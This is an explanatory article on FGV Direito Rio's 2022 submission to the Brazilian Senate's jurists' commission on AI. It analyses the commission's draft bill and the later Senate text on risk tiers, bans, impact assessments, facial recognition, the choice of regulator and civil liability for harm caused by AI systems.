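# FGV Direito Rio's 2022 contribution to the Brazilian Senate's jurists' commission on AI

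## The Senate commission, the Rio law school and the surviving record

In February 2022 the president of Brazil's Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a commission of eighteen legal experts to draft a general law on artificial intelligence. The commission, known by its Portuguese acronym CJSUBIA, held hearings, took written contributions and delivered a complete draft bill in December 2022. Pacheco introduced the commission's draft in May 2023 as PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill).

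FGV Direito Rio submitted contribution no. 88 in the commission's list. It is the Rio de Janeiro law school of Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private foundation with schools and research units in several cities. The school houses the Centro de Tecnologia e Sociedade (the centre), which studies law and technology, but nothing in the list confirms that the contribution was the centre's work.

### The three earlier bills

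Three AI bills were already before the Senate. RedeGN's opinion piece *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* attributes PL 5.051/2019 to Senator Styvenson Valentim and PL 872/2021 to Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo. The third, PL 21/2020, came from Deputy Eduardo Bismarck and had already passed the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. The commission was to draft a *substitutivo*, a single text that could replace all three.

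PL 21/2020 drew most of the criticism. Its critics thought it did little more than list principles and aims for AI. Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the commission's final report, records their objections. It runs to more than 900 pages and summarises the written contributions by theme. IRIS, an internet research institute, noted that the bill merely suggested that developers and operators try to identify and mitigate biases that conflict with existing law, and attached no consequence to ignoring the suggestion. IRIS also counted 44 definitions in the European Union's proposed AI Act and only one in the Brazilian bill.

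The ethics society AIRES and the Catholic university PUCRS pointed out that the bill's single definition excluded systems that follow preset rules or do not learn, so the law would not have covered the chess computer Deep Blue. A research group at Mackenzie university complained that the bill named no body with the power to enforce it.

Most business groups liked the bill's approach. They argued that AI changes too fast for detailed rules, and that Brazil's consumer code and its data protection law (the LGPD) already cover many of the harms people worry about. This is a reasonable case for a short law, but it doesn't address the complaint about enforcement. But the São Paulo commerce federation, which wanted the law to start from principles, warned that principles alone would not secure adequate risk assessments. The advertisers' association ABA, which was urging the Senate not to rush, conceded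 that the Chamber had passed PL 21/2020 too quickly and with too little public debate.

These groups were answering the commission's own consultation, so their criticism came too late to explain why Pacheco set the commission up. The reasons senators gave at the time were more general. At the opening session, Senator Eduardo Gomes asked who is legally responsible for an event that AI causes, and how to combat discriminatory algorithms such as those in facial recognition (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). Nobody at the opening of that session attacked PL 21/2020 by name. The commission's chair, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, credited Bismarck's bill with helping Brazil past its early hesitation about whether to regulate AI.

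### The commission's work in 2022

The commission opened on 30 March 2022 with 120 days to finish, which Cueva called very short. Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor, steered the drafting as rapporteur. Miriam Wimmer represented the data protection authority, the ANPD.

Ana Frazão expected the commission's members to agree on principles but disagree on how to achieve them. Danilo Doneda, another member, warned against treating AI as the next step after Brazil's internet law of 2014 and the LGPD of 2018. He said the main concepts were already well defined when lawmakers wrote those two laws, but the main concepts in AI were not.

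Public hearings followed on 28 and 29 April and on 12 and 13 May: twelve panels, more than fifty speakers and over thirty hours of testimony. The panels moved from what AI is and how to regulate it, through its uses and risks, to civil liability and supervision. On 18 May the commission split the drafting among five working groups:

| Working group | Coordinator |
|---|---|
| Concepts, foundations and principles | Clara Iglesias Keller |
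| Rights and governance rules | Miriam Wimmer |
| Risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment | Bruno Bioni |
| Measures to encourage innovation | Mariana Valente |
| Supervision and enforcement | Danilo Doneda |

An international seminar on 9 and 10 June added more than twenty speakers, among them the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Irina Orssich, who led AI policy at the European Commission. In July the Senate gave the commission another 120 days. Meanwhile, Senate consultants compared the bodies that oversee AI, or might later oversee it, in 31 countries.

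The members approved their report unanimously on 1 December and sent it to Pacheco on 6 December. The commission dedicated the report to the memory of Doneda, who had died by then.

The commission draft went well beyond PL 21/2020. It gave rights to people affected by AI systems, sorted systems by risk and set rules on who pays for harm. In their covering letter, the members rejected the idea that Brazil had to choose between protecting rights and encouraging innovation.

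The written contributions came to more than 2,000 pages. The Senado Federal gives their number as 102 in one part of the final report and 103 in another. The full list has 103 entries, two of which staff marked as duplicates. Staff also sorted contributors into civil society, government, academia, the private sector and individuals, and copied extracts into tables arranged by theme. If the original of a contribution is missing, those tables are the obvious place to look for its content.

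### Contribution no. 88 and the centre

The entry for no. 88 gives only the law school's name and the label "academia", with no signatory, date, page count or mention of the centre. Staff did record authors in some other cases. The entry for no. 72, for example, names five students and the two professors who supervised them. The lack of names in no. 88 could mean that the school submitted the text in its own name, or only that whoever compiled the list didn't copy the names down.

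According to the final report, the Senate put every contribution online in full. Several are easy to find there, including submissions from other parts of FGV, but the original of no. 88 has not been found. Nothing from FGV Direito Rio appears in the extract tables on the definition of AI and the structure of the law, or in the report's summary of contributions on fundamental rights, personal data, a regulator, risk-based regulation and facial recognition. If staff did extract no. 88, the passage would be in the later tables, on matters such as liability, bias and transparency. It therefore remains unclear who wrote the submission, how long it is, what positions it takes on risk, rights and liability, and whether the centre had any part in writing it.

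The submissions seem to have been numbered in order of arrival. If they were, no. 88 reached the Senate between 10 and 30 June 2022. FGV's judiciary research centre e-mailed submission no. 26 on 13 May. ITS-Rio's *Contribuição à Comissão de Juristas do Senado Federal* (2022), no. 78, was sent on the evening of 10 June, and the digital rights network Coalizão Direitos na Rede, listed as both no. 89 and no. 92, wrote on 30 June. The date range for no. 88 is inferred from these three e-mails and doesn't quite fit the report's own timeline, in which contributions close on 10 June.

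The centre had already published a critical report on the federal government's national AI strategy in 2021. Its researchers on AI policy in 2022 included Luca Belli, Yasmin Curzi and Walter Gaspar. Its name is also easily confused with that of ITS-Rio, the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade, a separate organisation in the same city that sent its own contribution and had its own speakers at the hearings.

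Belli is the only one of the centre's researchers firmly linked to the commission's hearings. The final report lists Belli, as a professor at FGV in Rio, on the second panel, on models of regulation. The panel took place on 28 April. The date follows from a speaker's remark at the next day's hearing, recorded in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), that the commission had held three panels the day before. Neither Curzi nor Gaspar appears among the speakers on the twelve panels.

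The final report quotes one line from Belli, which contrasts a useless law with one that people could translate into obligations and into specific, intelligible instructions. This supports binding duties but doesn't specify which ones. It was the majority view. The report cites twelve speakers who wanted more than a declaration of principles and four who preferred to keep the law general. Three of the other four members of Belli's panel were among the twelve. The fourth, the lawyer Ana Paula Bialer, wanted a law of principles and advised against spelling out rights in detail.

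### Other FGV voices

Several other parts of FGV also wrote to the commission, and they did not agree with one another. A citation to "FGV" in the record could therefore refer to any of them.

No. 26, *Contribuição ao Novo Marco Regulatório* (2022), came from CIAPJ FGV, the foundation's centre for research on the judiciary. It objected that PL 21/2020 did not clearly assign responsibilities or fix penalties, but approved of the bill's reliance on sector regulators. The final report counts it among the supporters of self-regulation.

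No. 49 was *Contribuição Conjunta à CJSUBIA* (2022), by IP.rec, a law and technology institute in Recife, and CEPI FGV Direito SP, a research centre at FGV's São Paulo law school. The two organisations wanted the new law to go beyond principles and fill gaps left by other laws, and they cautioned against legislating just to have a law. They asked the commission to consider whether existing bodies could handle supervision before it created a new one.

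São Paulo law students sent two more contributions, nos. 7 and 72. The final report cites a proposal under the name FGV Direito SP for a new regulatory agency that could inspect AI systems without exposing companies' trade secrets. Another text from FGV in São Paulo suggested looking at the existing bodies before deciding whether Brazil needed a new AI regulator. Neither text shows the Rio school's position on the question.

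The hearings had a similar mix. Besides Belli, the panels included Heloisa Estellita of FGV in São Paulo, Sílvio Almeida of its São Paulo business school and Alexandre Pacheco da Silva of CEPI.

Filipe Medon, one of the commission's eighteen members, may have been affiliated with FGV Direito Rio in 2022, which would have given the school a voice in the drafting as well as in the consultation. Cueva's roll call at the opening session and the final report's list of members both name Medon without an institution, so neither shows whether the affiliation existed. Even if it did, Medon's votes and drafting would be part of the commission's work and would not be evidence of what the school or the centre believed.

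### The bill since 2023

After Pacheco introduced PL 2338/2023 in May 2023, the Senate set up a temporary committee on AI on 15 August to examine it. From then on the Senate handled all its AI bills together, according to the committee's report by its rapporteur, Gomes. The Senate approved an amended version (the Senate text) in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up. In October 2025 the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025) was still sending that committee's advisers suggestions on how to improve the drafting. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. He said that the Chamber was still working on its text and that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By 16 July Congress had put the vote off until after the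 2026 elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

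## Sorting AI systems by risk

Under risk-based regulation, companies and public bodies have stricter duties when their use of AI could cause more harm. A spam filter needs little oversight, while a system that ranks job applicants needs testing, records and a person who can overrule it. A few uses may be dangerous enough to ban. The use usually matters more than the technology, since similar image-recognition software can sort fruit or pick a suspect out of a crowd.

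A law can sort AI systems by risk using a fixed list of risky uses, such as credit scoring or border control. Companies can then check whether their systems are on the list, but the list goes out of date. The law can instead set general criteria, such as how many people a system affects or whether its harm is reversible, and have someone apply them case by case. Criteria work better for new products, but they leave companies less sure of their obligations.

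PL 21/2020 directed public authorities to practise "risk-based management" but didn't define any levels of risk. AIRES and PUCRS warned the commission that the lack of definitions could lead to subjective judgments and legal uncertainty. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law complained that the bills gave no meaningful guidance on distinguishing lower risks from higher ones.

The Senado Federal's final report describes risk-based regulation as a point of consensus across all sectors, but contributors disagreed about who should classify systems and when, and about whether the law should ban anything.

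### The law school's one surviving proposal

The original of contribution no. 88 is missing, so nobody can compare it with the commission draft on risk tiers, bans, impact assessments or the choice of regulator. One line from the school survives in the final report's chapter on liability. It proposes a principle of "self-monitoring of algorithms" in competition law to define due diligence. The Senado Federal gives no reasons for the proposal, but the argument is probably that a company's algorithm can harm competition without anyone ordering it to, so enforcers need a standard of care to hold the company liable. A duty to monitor its own algorithms would provide that standard.

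This duty would apply because of competition law, whatever the system's risk tier. The commission's draft has no equivalent. Pricing algorithms are not on its high-risk list, and the governance duties it places on all AI systems concern safety and the rights of affected people.

### How the commission draft classifies a system

Before selling a system or using it in a service, the supplier would have to assess it and classify its risk. A supplier who decided that the system wasn't high risk would have to document the assessment. The supervising authority could overrule the classification and penalise a fraudulent, incomplete or untrue assessment.

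The commission's draft, delivered six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, has only one provision on general-purpose systems. It would require suppliers to assess the uses they indicated, but it does not cover dangerous uses that a customer finds and the supplier never mentioned.

The top tier, excessive risk, contains three outright bans:

- subliminal techniques that lead people to endanger their own health or safety;
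- systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a specific group, such as children or disabled people, to the same end;
- social scoring by public authorities, meaning a universal score for behaviour or personality that determines access to goods, services and public policies.

Anyone who broke a ban would face at least a fine, and a company would also have its activities suspended. Fines could reach 50 million reais per infringement, but a private company's fine also could not exceed 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil.

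The social scoring ban applies only to the state, and only to scoring that is "illegitimate or disproportionate". Two individual contributors, João Paulo Candia Veiga and Thiago Gomes Marcilio, had asked the commission to ban scoring by private bodies as well.

Coalizão Direitos na Rede had asked for bans on facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, autonomous weapons, emotion recognition and social scoring. Of these, the commission's draft bans only social scoring. It allows facial recognition in public spaces only under certain conditions, permits predictive policing as a high-risk use, requires that people be told about emotion recognition, and doesn't mention autonomous weapons.

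The tier below the bans covers fourteen high-risk uses. These include safety devices in critical infrastructure, school admissions, hiring and managing workers, access to essential services, credit scoring, emergency dispatch, the courts, healthcare, biometric identification, policing and border control.

The authority could add a use to this list, or to the list of excessive-risk uses, if the use met at least one of nine criteria. These include large scale, harm that is hard to reverse, effects on a vulnerable group, low transparency and a record of harm by similar systems. So the draft uses the criteria mainly to extend its lists.

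One criterion, which almost any system could meet, is that a system could negatively affect people's rights or their use of a service. The effective limits on the authority are procedural, since it would have to consult the relevant sector regulator, hold a public consultation and hearing, and analyse the regulatory impact. This is still a lot of power to give a body that the draft doesn't name, especially as the power extends to new prohibitions.

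### Algorithmic impact assessments

Every high-risk system would need an algorithmic impact assessment. A functionally independent team with technical, scientific and legal knowledge would prepare the assessment, identify and mitigate the risks, and then monitor the system. The assessment would record the likelihood and severity of harm, the number of people at risk, the system's benefits, the test results and any risk remaining after mitigation. The authority could decide when the team had to come from outside the company.

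If the harm might be irreversible, the team would also have to consider incomplete or even speculative evidence. Under the draft, the assessment would be continuous, and each periodic update would include some public participation.

The supplier or user would send the assessment to the authority and publish its conclusions, except where they would reveal trade secrets. The authority would collect the public documents in an open database of high-risk systems. In its covering letter, the commission presented the database as a way to reduce the information gap between those who run AI systems and everyone else.

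Febraban, the banking federation, questioned whether companies needed another impact report when the LGPD already provides for one on personal data. IRIS thought impact reports essential and pointed out that Brazilian environmental law also uses them. Febraban's objection is strong for a credit model built on personal data, and the draft has no rule for combining the two reports. The objection is weaker for a system that controls traffic lights or the water supply, because such a system could do great harm without processing any personal data.

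### Facial recognition in a metro station

Contributors disagreed about facial recognition. Coalizão Direitos na Rede wanted a total ban on its use in public security, and the consumer institute Idec wanted a wider ban on remote biometric technologies. The Federal Police opposed a ban, arguing that a trained officer would make the final decision and be responsible for any mistake. The federal public defenders' training school proposed a ban or moratorium with narrow exceptions fixed in advance. The draft is closest to the public defenders' proposal and includes a human check like the one the police described.

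Suppose the police want cameras in a metro station to compare every passing face with photographs of wanted people. The supplier would start with the preliminary assessment and find biometric identification on the high-risk list. But the system would also identify people continuously, at a distance, in a space open to the public, so under a stricter rule the police could use it only if a specific federal law allowed them to.

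Even if Congress passed the law, the police would still need a judge's authorisation connected to an individual criminal case and one of three grounds: a crime with a maximum prison sentence of more than two years, a search for victims or missing people, or a crime in progress. The two-year threshold is low enough to include simple theft, which carried up to four years in 2022. A judge could therefore in principle let the police scan every passenger to find one phone thief, though the federal law would have to require proportionality. The third ground is odd because its wording seems to require a judge's order even while the crime is happening.

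The high-risk rules would require the police to test the system, keep automatic logs and carry out an impact assessment. As a public body, they would also have to hold a consultation and a hearing beforehand and issue rules to protect passengers. They could not process data on race without express legal permission. This restriction would interfere with their duty to test for discriminatory bias, because it is hard to check whether a system misidentifies Black passengers more often without recording who is Black.

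When the cameras flagged someone, an officer would have to review the match before acting. The police would have to stop using the system if the impact assessment found risks they could neither remove nor substantially reduce. Review might catch false matches, but it wouldn't address the objections of passengers who don't want to be scanned at all.

Other cameras in the same station could fall under quite different rules:

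| Use in the station | Likely treatment under the commission draft |
|---|---|
| Police scan all faces for suspects | Forbidden without a specific federal law, a judge's authorisation and one of the three grounds |
| Private operator scans faces for known fare dodgers | High risk, unless this counts as public security |
| Gate checks a passenger's face against an enrolled photograph | Probably high risk, as the draft doesn't separate identification from verification |
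| Advertising screen guesses passengers' moods | Not on the high-risk list, but passengers must be told |

The private operator's cameras are the hardest case. They could scan as many people as the police cameras, but the operator might not need a federal law or a judge's authorization, because the special rule applies only to "public security", which the draft doesn't define.

### Objections to the tiers

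Many business groups objected to having the law classify systems in advance. Brasscom, which represents technology companies, thought organisations should decide for themselves which of their activities were high risk. In a joint submission, eighteen business associations asked for risk to be judged in context and after the fact.

At the hearing of 29 April, Gustavo Xavier de Camargo of P&D Brasil, an association of technology manufacturers, argued for judging risk by context. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, Camargo borrowed an example from the previous day, saying that a driverless machine sowing seeds on a farm is much less dangerous than a driverless car on a street. Camargo warned that too many duties on low-risk industrial systems could make them unviable. Samanta Oliveira, speaking for the online services association ABO2O, agreed that context mattered but wanted the law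 to set criteria for high and unacceptable risk.

The draft handles the farm example well because it classes autonomous vehicles as high risk only if their use could endanger people, so a machine in an empty field is not subject to the extra duties. But some entries have no such qualifier. For example, any system that rates a person's creditworthiness is high risk, however small the loan.

Self-classification allows companies to define their own practices as not risky, a problem Eike Gräf raised at the June seminar. Idec wanted an impartial assessment before release, under rules set by the authority. The draft lets suppliers make the first classification, but requires them to use a statutory list and allows the authority to correct them.

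A weakness of this compromise is that suppliers would have to notify the authority only about systems they have themselves classified as high risk. If a private company wrongly classifies a system as low risk, the authority may not see the assessment until someone complains. Public bodies would have to publish their preliminary assessments at every risk level, so their mistakes would be harder to hide.

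Businesses disagreed on this. The internet association Abranet asked for very clear criteria so that companies would know what to expect. At the seminar, the legal scholar Mafalda Miranda Barbosa questioned whether a list of high-risk systems made sense, and thought it much more important to define what makes a system dangerous. Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell, also a legal scholar, granted that lists are predictable but noted that a system can become risky as it develops, or when someone combines it with another. The authority's power to reclassify systems and extend the list partly addresses these doubts if it acts quickly, but the consultation, hearing and impact analysis required before each addition might prevent that.

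The e-commerce chamber Camara-e.net opposed all bans, arguing that the law should require proportionate safeguards for even the riskiest uses and let the technology go ahead. Pam Dixon told the seminar that bans don't last and that high-risk systems need a deeper solution. Irina Orssich and two German legal scholars, Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann and Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, defended prohibiting some uses. Their argument is stronger when harm is the system's purpose, because no safeguard can fix a product designed to exploit someone's disability. Facial recognition is a harder case, because safeguards can reduce its errors but cannot make it less of a surveillance tool.

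### Choosing a regulator

Private-sector contributors overwhelmingly opposed a new AI regulator. They feared overlapping powers or thought it was too early to decide, and many preferred to leave AI to the regulators of each sector. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership wanted existing regulators, including the ANPD, to work together through a coordinating body. The Economy Ministry's innovation secretariat suggested a national authority for cross-cutting policy, with sector bodies monitoring the companies in their fields. P&D Brasil was more open to a central regulator than most business groups, and wanted the law to settle the question.

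Coalizão Direitos na Rede and IP.rec argued that a new regulator would have almost nothing to do under a bill of principles like PL 21/2020. The commission draft removes that problem by creating duties to enforce. It leaves the executive branch to designate a new or existing body as the central authority, which would coordinate with sector regulators through a permanent forum.

In *Good and Bad Practices in AI Regulation*, an undated set of slides for the Council of Europe, Belli, the centre's head, calls for broad public debate, the use of existing law such as the LGPD, and regulators with adequate resources. The slides don't cover risk tiers or show what the law school told the commission.

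The draft does fairly well by Belli's standards on participation, since the authority would have to consult the public before issuing rules. It does worse on resources, because it gives the authority thirteen tasks, from writing rules to imposing penalties, but no budget or staff. An underfunded authority would struggle most with misclassified systems that nobody had reported.

### What the Senate changed

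The bill changed several times in the Senate. Dalmoro's *Atuação Parlamentar e a Teoria da Regulação Responsiva na Regulação da IA* compares four versions, from Pacheco's original to the one the full Senate approved. On 24 April 2024, Gomes proposed replacing the single designated authority with a national system for AI regulation and governance (SIA). CADE (2024), the competition authority, sent comments the following month because the proposal would make it a member of the SIA.

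The Senate text keeps the SIA and makes the ANPD its coordinator, a choice the commission had left to the executive. It also keeps the excessive-risk and high-risk tiers but bans more systems, including autonomous weapons and systems that profile people to predict whether they will commit crimes. The commission had classed these profiling systems as high risk.

The Senate text also bans real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, but the exceptions are in the bill itself. The commission draft had also required a separate federal law, so the police in the metro station would have one fewer legal requirement to meet under the Senate text.

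## Who pays when an AI system causes harm

Civil liability rules determine who pays when an AI system causes harm despite testing and impact assessments. Much of the debate in 2022 was about what the victim should have to prove.

Under fault-based liability, the victim has to prove that they suffered harm, that the defendant caused it, and that the defendant acted negligently or intentionally. Under presumed fault, the court assumes the defendant was at fault unless the defendant proves otherwise. Under strict liability, a company has to pay for harm its system caused even if the company did nothing wrong.

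### A missed tumour

Suppose a private hospital buys software that reads chest scans. The software marks a patient's scan as clear and the radiologist agrees. Eight months later another doctor finds a tumour that was visible on the original scan, and by then it has spread.

| Regime | What the patient must prove | How the hospital or supplier could win |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based | Harm, causation and fault, such as poor testing | Point to gaps in the patient's evidence |
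| Presumed fault | Harm and causation | Prove that it tested, updated and monitored the software properly |
| Strict | Harm and causation | Prove that something else entirely caused the harm |

Under fault-based liability, the patient's main difficulty is getting evidence. The supplier holds the test results and may call them trade secrets, and perhaps nobody can explain why the software missed the tumour. Presumed fault shifts the burden of proof to the companies. But a supplier with good records could still win, since even carefully built software misses some tumours. Only strict liability would make the supplier pay for an error that reasonable care would not have prevented.

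None of the three regimes helps the patient prove causation. The hospital could argue that the cancer would have spread anyway, and the patient would need medical evidence that an earlier diagnosis would have changed the outcome, which can be harder to prove than carelessness.

The radiologist is in a different position from the companies because Brazil's consumer code generally makes businesses strictly liable but holds independent professionals liable only for fault. According to Senado Federal's transcript of the 13 May 2022 hearing, the lawyer Gisela Sampaio thought that a doctor who followed a medical app's treatment recommendation would probably still be liable only for fault, but could not escape liability by blaming the app.

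### The rule the commission inherited

PL 21/2020 made fault-based liability the general rule through a guideline for public authorities, which Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) quoted in full. Future liability rules were to rest on fault unless another law provided otherwise, and to consider each party's actual role and its "reasonable efforts" to meet international standards and best market practice.

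The bill kept strict liability for consumer relations, so its general rule probably would not have applied to the hospital patient. The rule mattered more to people who had bought nothing, such as a job applicant wrongly rejected by software or a shopkeeper driven out of business by a rival's pricing algorithm.

The coalition objected that the rule would let developers cause harm without answering for it. It said victims would have to prove the damage, which isn't quite the right complaint, because they have to do that under every regime. Its argument about competition law is better. A company could say that nobody had ordered its algorithm to fix prices and that no director knew it was doing so. The coalition took this defence seriously because it might well be true. It thought competition law was open-ended enough to cover such cases, but only with more detailed rules and objective criteria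 for an infringement.

AIRES and PUCRS wanted to keep fault-based liability where it could work, because they thought it encouraged good governance. Their proposed wording allowed it only when the system was not opaque and trade secrets did not hide how it worked. If either obstacle prevented anyone from assessing fault, liability would be strict unless a specific law provided otherwise. This directly addresses the difficulty of proving fault, and it gives companies a reason to open up their systems to qualify for the milder rule. But much commercial AI is both opaque and secret, so strict liability, meant as the exception, might apply in most cases.

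Others wanted to go further. Idec asked for strict liability as the default throughout the supply chain. The Mackenzie research group wanted it for both public and private bodies, along with uncapped compensation and a compulsory insurance fund for high-risk uses. IP.rec thought neither fault-based nor strict liability quite suited AI, and suggested an intermediate model that would cover risks such as choosing or supervising a system poorly.

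Business groups disagreed about liability. The national industry confederation CNI, the insurers' confederation CNSeg, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp and the São Paulo commerce federation asked for fault-based liability, while Febraban, Brasscom and Camara-e.net asked the commission to leave existing law alone. The two São Paulo federations used largely identical wording on liability, so their submissions shouldn't count as two independent opinions on it.

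Unlike its peers, P&D Brasil recommended strict liability for operators of high-risk systems and fault-based liability for everything else, citing a European Parliament resolution of October 2020. CIAPJ FGV, the foundation's judiciary research centre, also wanted liability rules to vary with risk.

### What the law school wrote

The law school's line about "self-monitoring of algorithms" comes from a four-sentence passage of contribution no. 88, which staff copied into the annex of the Senado Federal's final report. The passage explains the idea.

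FGV Direito Rio's 2022 contribution starts from competition law, which defines "intention" broadly enough that a company that fails to take due care can have an implicit intention to break the rules. Self-monitoring would define due care, especially for dominant companies. The school also warned that a law that set out principles without specific obligations could create serious uncertainty. To reduce that uncertainty, it suggested a "safe harbour", an exemption from liability for companies that adopt measures to ensure supervision and thereby reduce discrimination and exploitation by algorithms.

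The passage does not specify which of the three regimes should apply to AI in general, who should have to prove what, or which measures would earn the exemption. It is also unclear whether the safe harbour would block a victim's claim for damages or only a penalty under competition law.

The proposal fits most easily with fault-based liability or presumed fault, since both depend on how careful the company was. If the safe harbour covered damages, it would create an exception to strict liability, and the patient with the missed tumour might get nothing from a hospital that had taken the approved measures. This is an inference from how a safe harbour works, and it doesn't show that the school opposed strict liability.

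The school seems to have been more confident than the coalition that competition law's existing idea of intention could cover harm by algorithms.

### Panel 10

The commission devoted its tenth panel, on 13 May, to liability. Filipe Medon and Danilo Doneda moderated. Medon opened by saying the main aim should be full compensation for victims, and questioned whether Brazil needed new legislation on the subject.

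All four speakers rejected fault as the general rule. Anderson Schreiber, of Rio de Janeiro's state university, thought it pointless for one statute to declare a preference that a later statute would have to turn into a rule. Schreiber also compared a single regime for AI to a single regime for every use of medical techniques. Caitlin Mulholland, of the Catholic university in Rio, said the opacity of AI systems would make proving fault too heavy a burden for victims.

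Nelson Rosenvald, of the civil liability institute Iberc, wanted courts to distinguish careful companies from those that do nothing, and to reward exceptional care while keeping liability strict. This resembles the law school's safe harbour, but Rosenvald did not propose a full exemption.

The moderators then asked whether the bill should deal with liability. Schreiber said absolutely not, Mulholland thought it would be harmful, and Sampaio called it reckless. They feared that a general AI law would be too crude for cases as different as a driverless car and an app that recommends films. Rosenvald was more open to a rule and suggested a regularly updated list of high-risk activities could limit judges' discretion.

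Medon knew this argument well, as Schreiber had supervised Medon's book on AI and liability. The commission wrote a general liability rule anyway.

### The commission draft's rule

Under the commission draft, a supplier or operator whose AI system causes harm must repair that harm in full, however autonomous the system is. A company therefore can't defend itself by saying that the software acted on its own.

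Under the draft, suppliers and operators are strictly liable for harm caused by high-risk and excessive-risk systems, and each pays in proportion to its part in the harm. For all other systems, the draft presumes fault. Suppliers and operators can escape liability by proving that they did not put the system into circulation, use it or profit from it, or that the harm came entirely from the victim, a third party or an external event beyond their control.

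This rule reverses PL 21/2020. Victims would no longer have to prove that a supplier or operator was at fault, whatever the system's risk level. The commission's covering letter presents the rule as an extension of the draft's risk tiers. It is close to what P&D Brasil had asked for, except that fault in the lower tier would be presumed rather than proved by the victim.

Healthcare is on the high-risk list, so the patient with the missed tumour would have a claim in strict liability. The proportional rule could still leave the patient without full compensation. Suppose a court sets the damage at 100,000 reais and attributes 70% of it to the supplier and 30% to the hospital. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the draft's wording suggests that the patient would recover only 30,000 reais.

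Under joint liability, which Idec had requested, the patient could collect the whole sum from the hospital. IRIS pointed out that existing law lets victims receive prompt compensation and leaves the companies to divide the bill afterwards. The proportional rule matched liability to each company's role, as Brasscom, ABO2O and other business groups had wanted.

The draft leaves consumer cases under the consumer code "without prejudice" to its own rules. That may protect the hospital patient, but it may also create a new dispute if the radiologist runs a private practice and bought the software personally. The consumer code would make the radiologist, as a professional, liable only for fault, while the draft would impose strict liability on the radiologist as an operator of a high-risk system. The liability chapter has no rule for which prevails.

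The draft contains no safe harbour of the kind the law school suggested. A company that followed a voluntary code of good practice could cite this as a sign of good faith when the authority set a penalty, but not as a defence to a strict liability claim. In the lower tier, following the code could presumably help the company rebut the presumption of fault.

### Would strict liability deter innovation?

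Febraban warned that strict liability could stifle technological development, and the commerce federation expected companies to pass the cost on to consumers. ABO2O argued that companies will invest less in preventing harm if they have to pay however careful they are. I don't think this is true in general, because a company that pays for every harm saves money whenever it prevents one.

The argument is stronger when more care would not have prevented the harm. Brasscom described harm caused by a system's unpredictable behaviour after everyone involved has taken every available precaution. In such cases, strict liability works like an extra cost of using AI and might keep some useful products off the market.

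IRIS argued, however, that relieving companies of that cost means imposing it on individuals, and a hospital or software supplier can usually spread the loss more easily than a patient. The business passages in the final report give no figures, so they don't show how large the deterrent would be. Mulholland and Rosenvald favoured compulsory insurance and compensation funds, which would make the cost more predictable, but the draft's liability chapter provides for neither.

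The technology industry council ITIC added that no government, not even the European Union, had tried to apply strict liability to AI systems. The resolution that P&D Brasil cited weakens this point, since in it the European Parliament recommended strict liability for high-risk systems. But the recommendation was not law, so Brazil would still have been early to adopt such a rule.

### Disputes over classification

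Because the risk tier determines the liability regime, the parties to a lawsuit under the draft could begin by arguing about the tier. A careful supplier would have good reason to call its system low risk, since it could then defend itself by proving that it had taken care. The liability chapter doesn't specify whether a court must accept the supplier's classification, or what happens if the authority adds a use to the high-risk list after the harm has occurred.

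Because fault is presumed, a victim who loses the argument about the tier still doesn't have to prove it. Under P&D Brasil's version, that victim would have to prove fault, which would mean searching for the supplier's test records. The argument about the tier would matter most when the company had been careful and the harm happened anyway.

### Whether existing law is enough

Several business groups and most of panel 10 wanted to rely on existing law, but they expected different results. Business groups such as Febraban hoped to avoid a general rule of strict liability. The panel's speakers thought existing law would often impose strict liability anyway, through the consumer code, the constitutional rule on harm by public bodies, and a Civil Code clause on inherently risky activities.

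The panel's case is convincing for consumers and people harmed by the state. It is weaker for everyone else, because they would often depend on the Civil Code clause, which Mulholland acknowledged courts rarely apply. A rejected job applicant would have to persuade a judge that automated hiring is a risky activity. The commission draft settles that question by listing hiring as high-risk.

FGV Direito SP, the foundation's São Paulo law school, also saw possible answers in existing civil law, including a judge's power to shift the burden of proof. But it doubted how well this would work for AI, since both sides might lack full information about how the system operates. Under presumed fault, the company is at a disadvantage when that information is missing.

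### The Senate text's rule

Under the Senate text, a system's risk tier no longer automatically determines the liability regime. Consumer cases fall under the consumer code, and other cases fall under the Civil Code and any special laws. Judges must choose the regime in each case, considering the system's autonomy and risk level and the kind of parties involved.

Judges must also shift the burden of proof in the victim's favour if the victim is in a weak position to prove the case, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. This addresses the opacity problem that AIRES and PUCRS had raised, but with a different remedy.

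The change brings the bill much closer to what panel 10 recommended. The hospital patient would probably lose little, because the consumer code would still apply. The job applicant would no longer be guaranteed strict liability and would have to argue for it in court.
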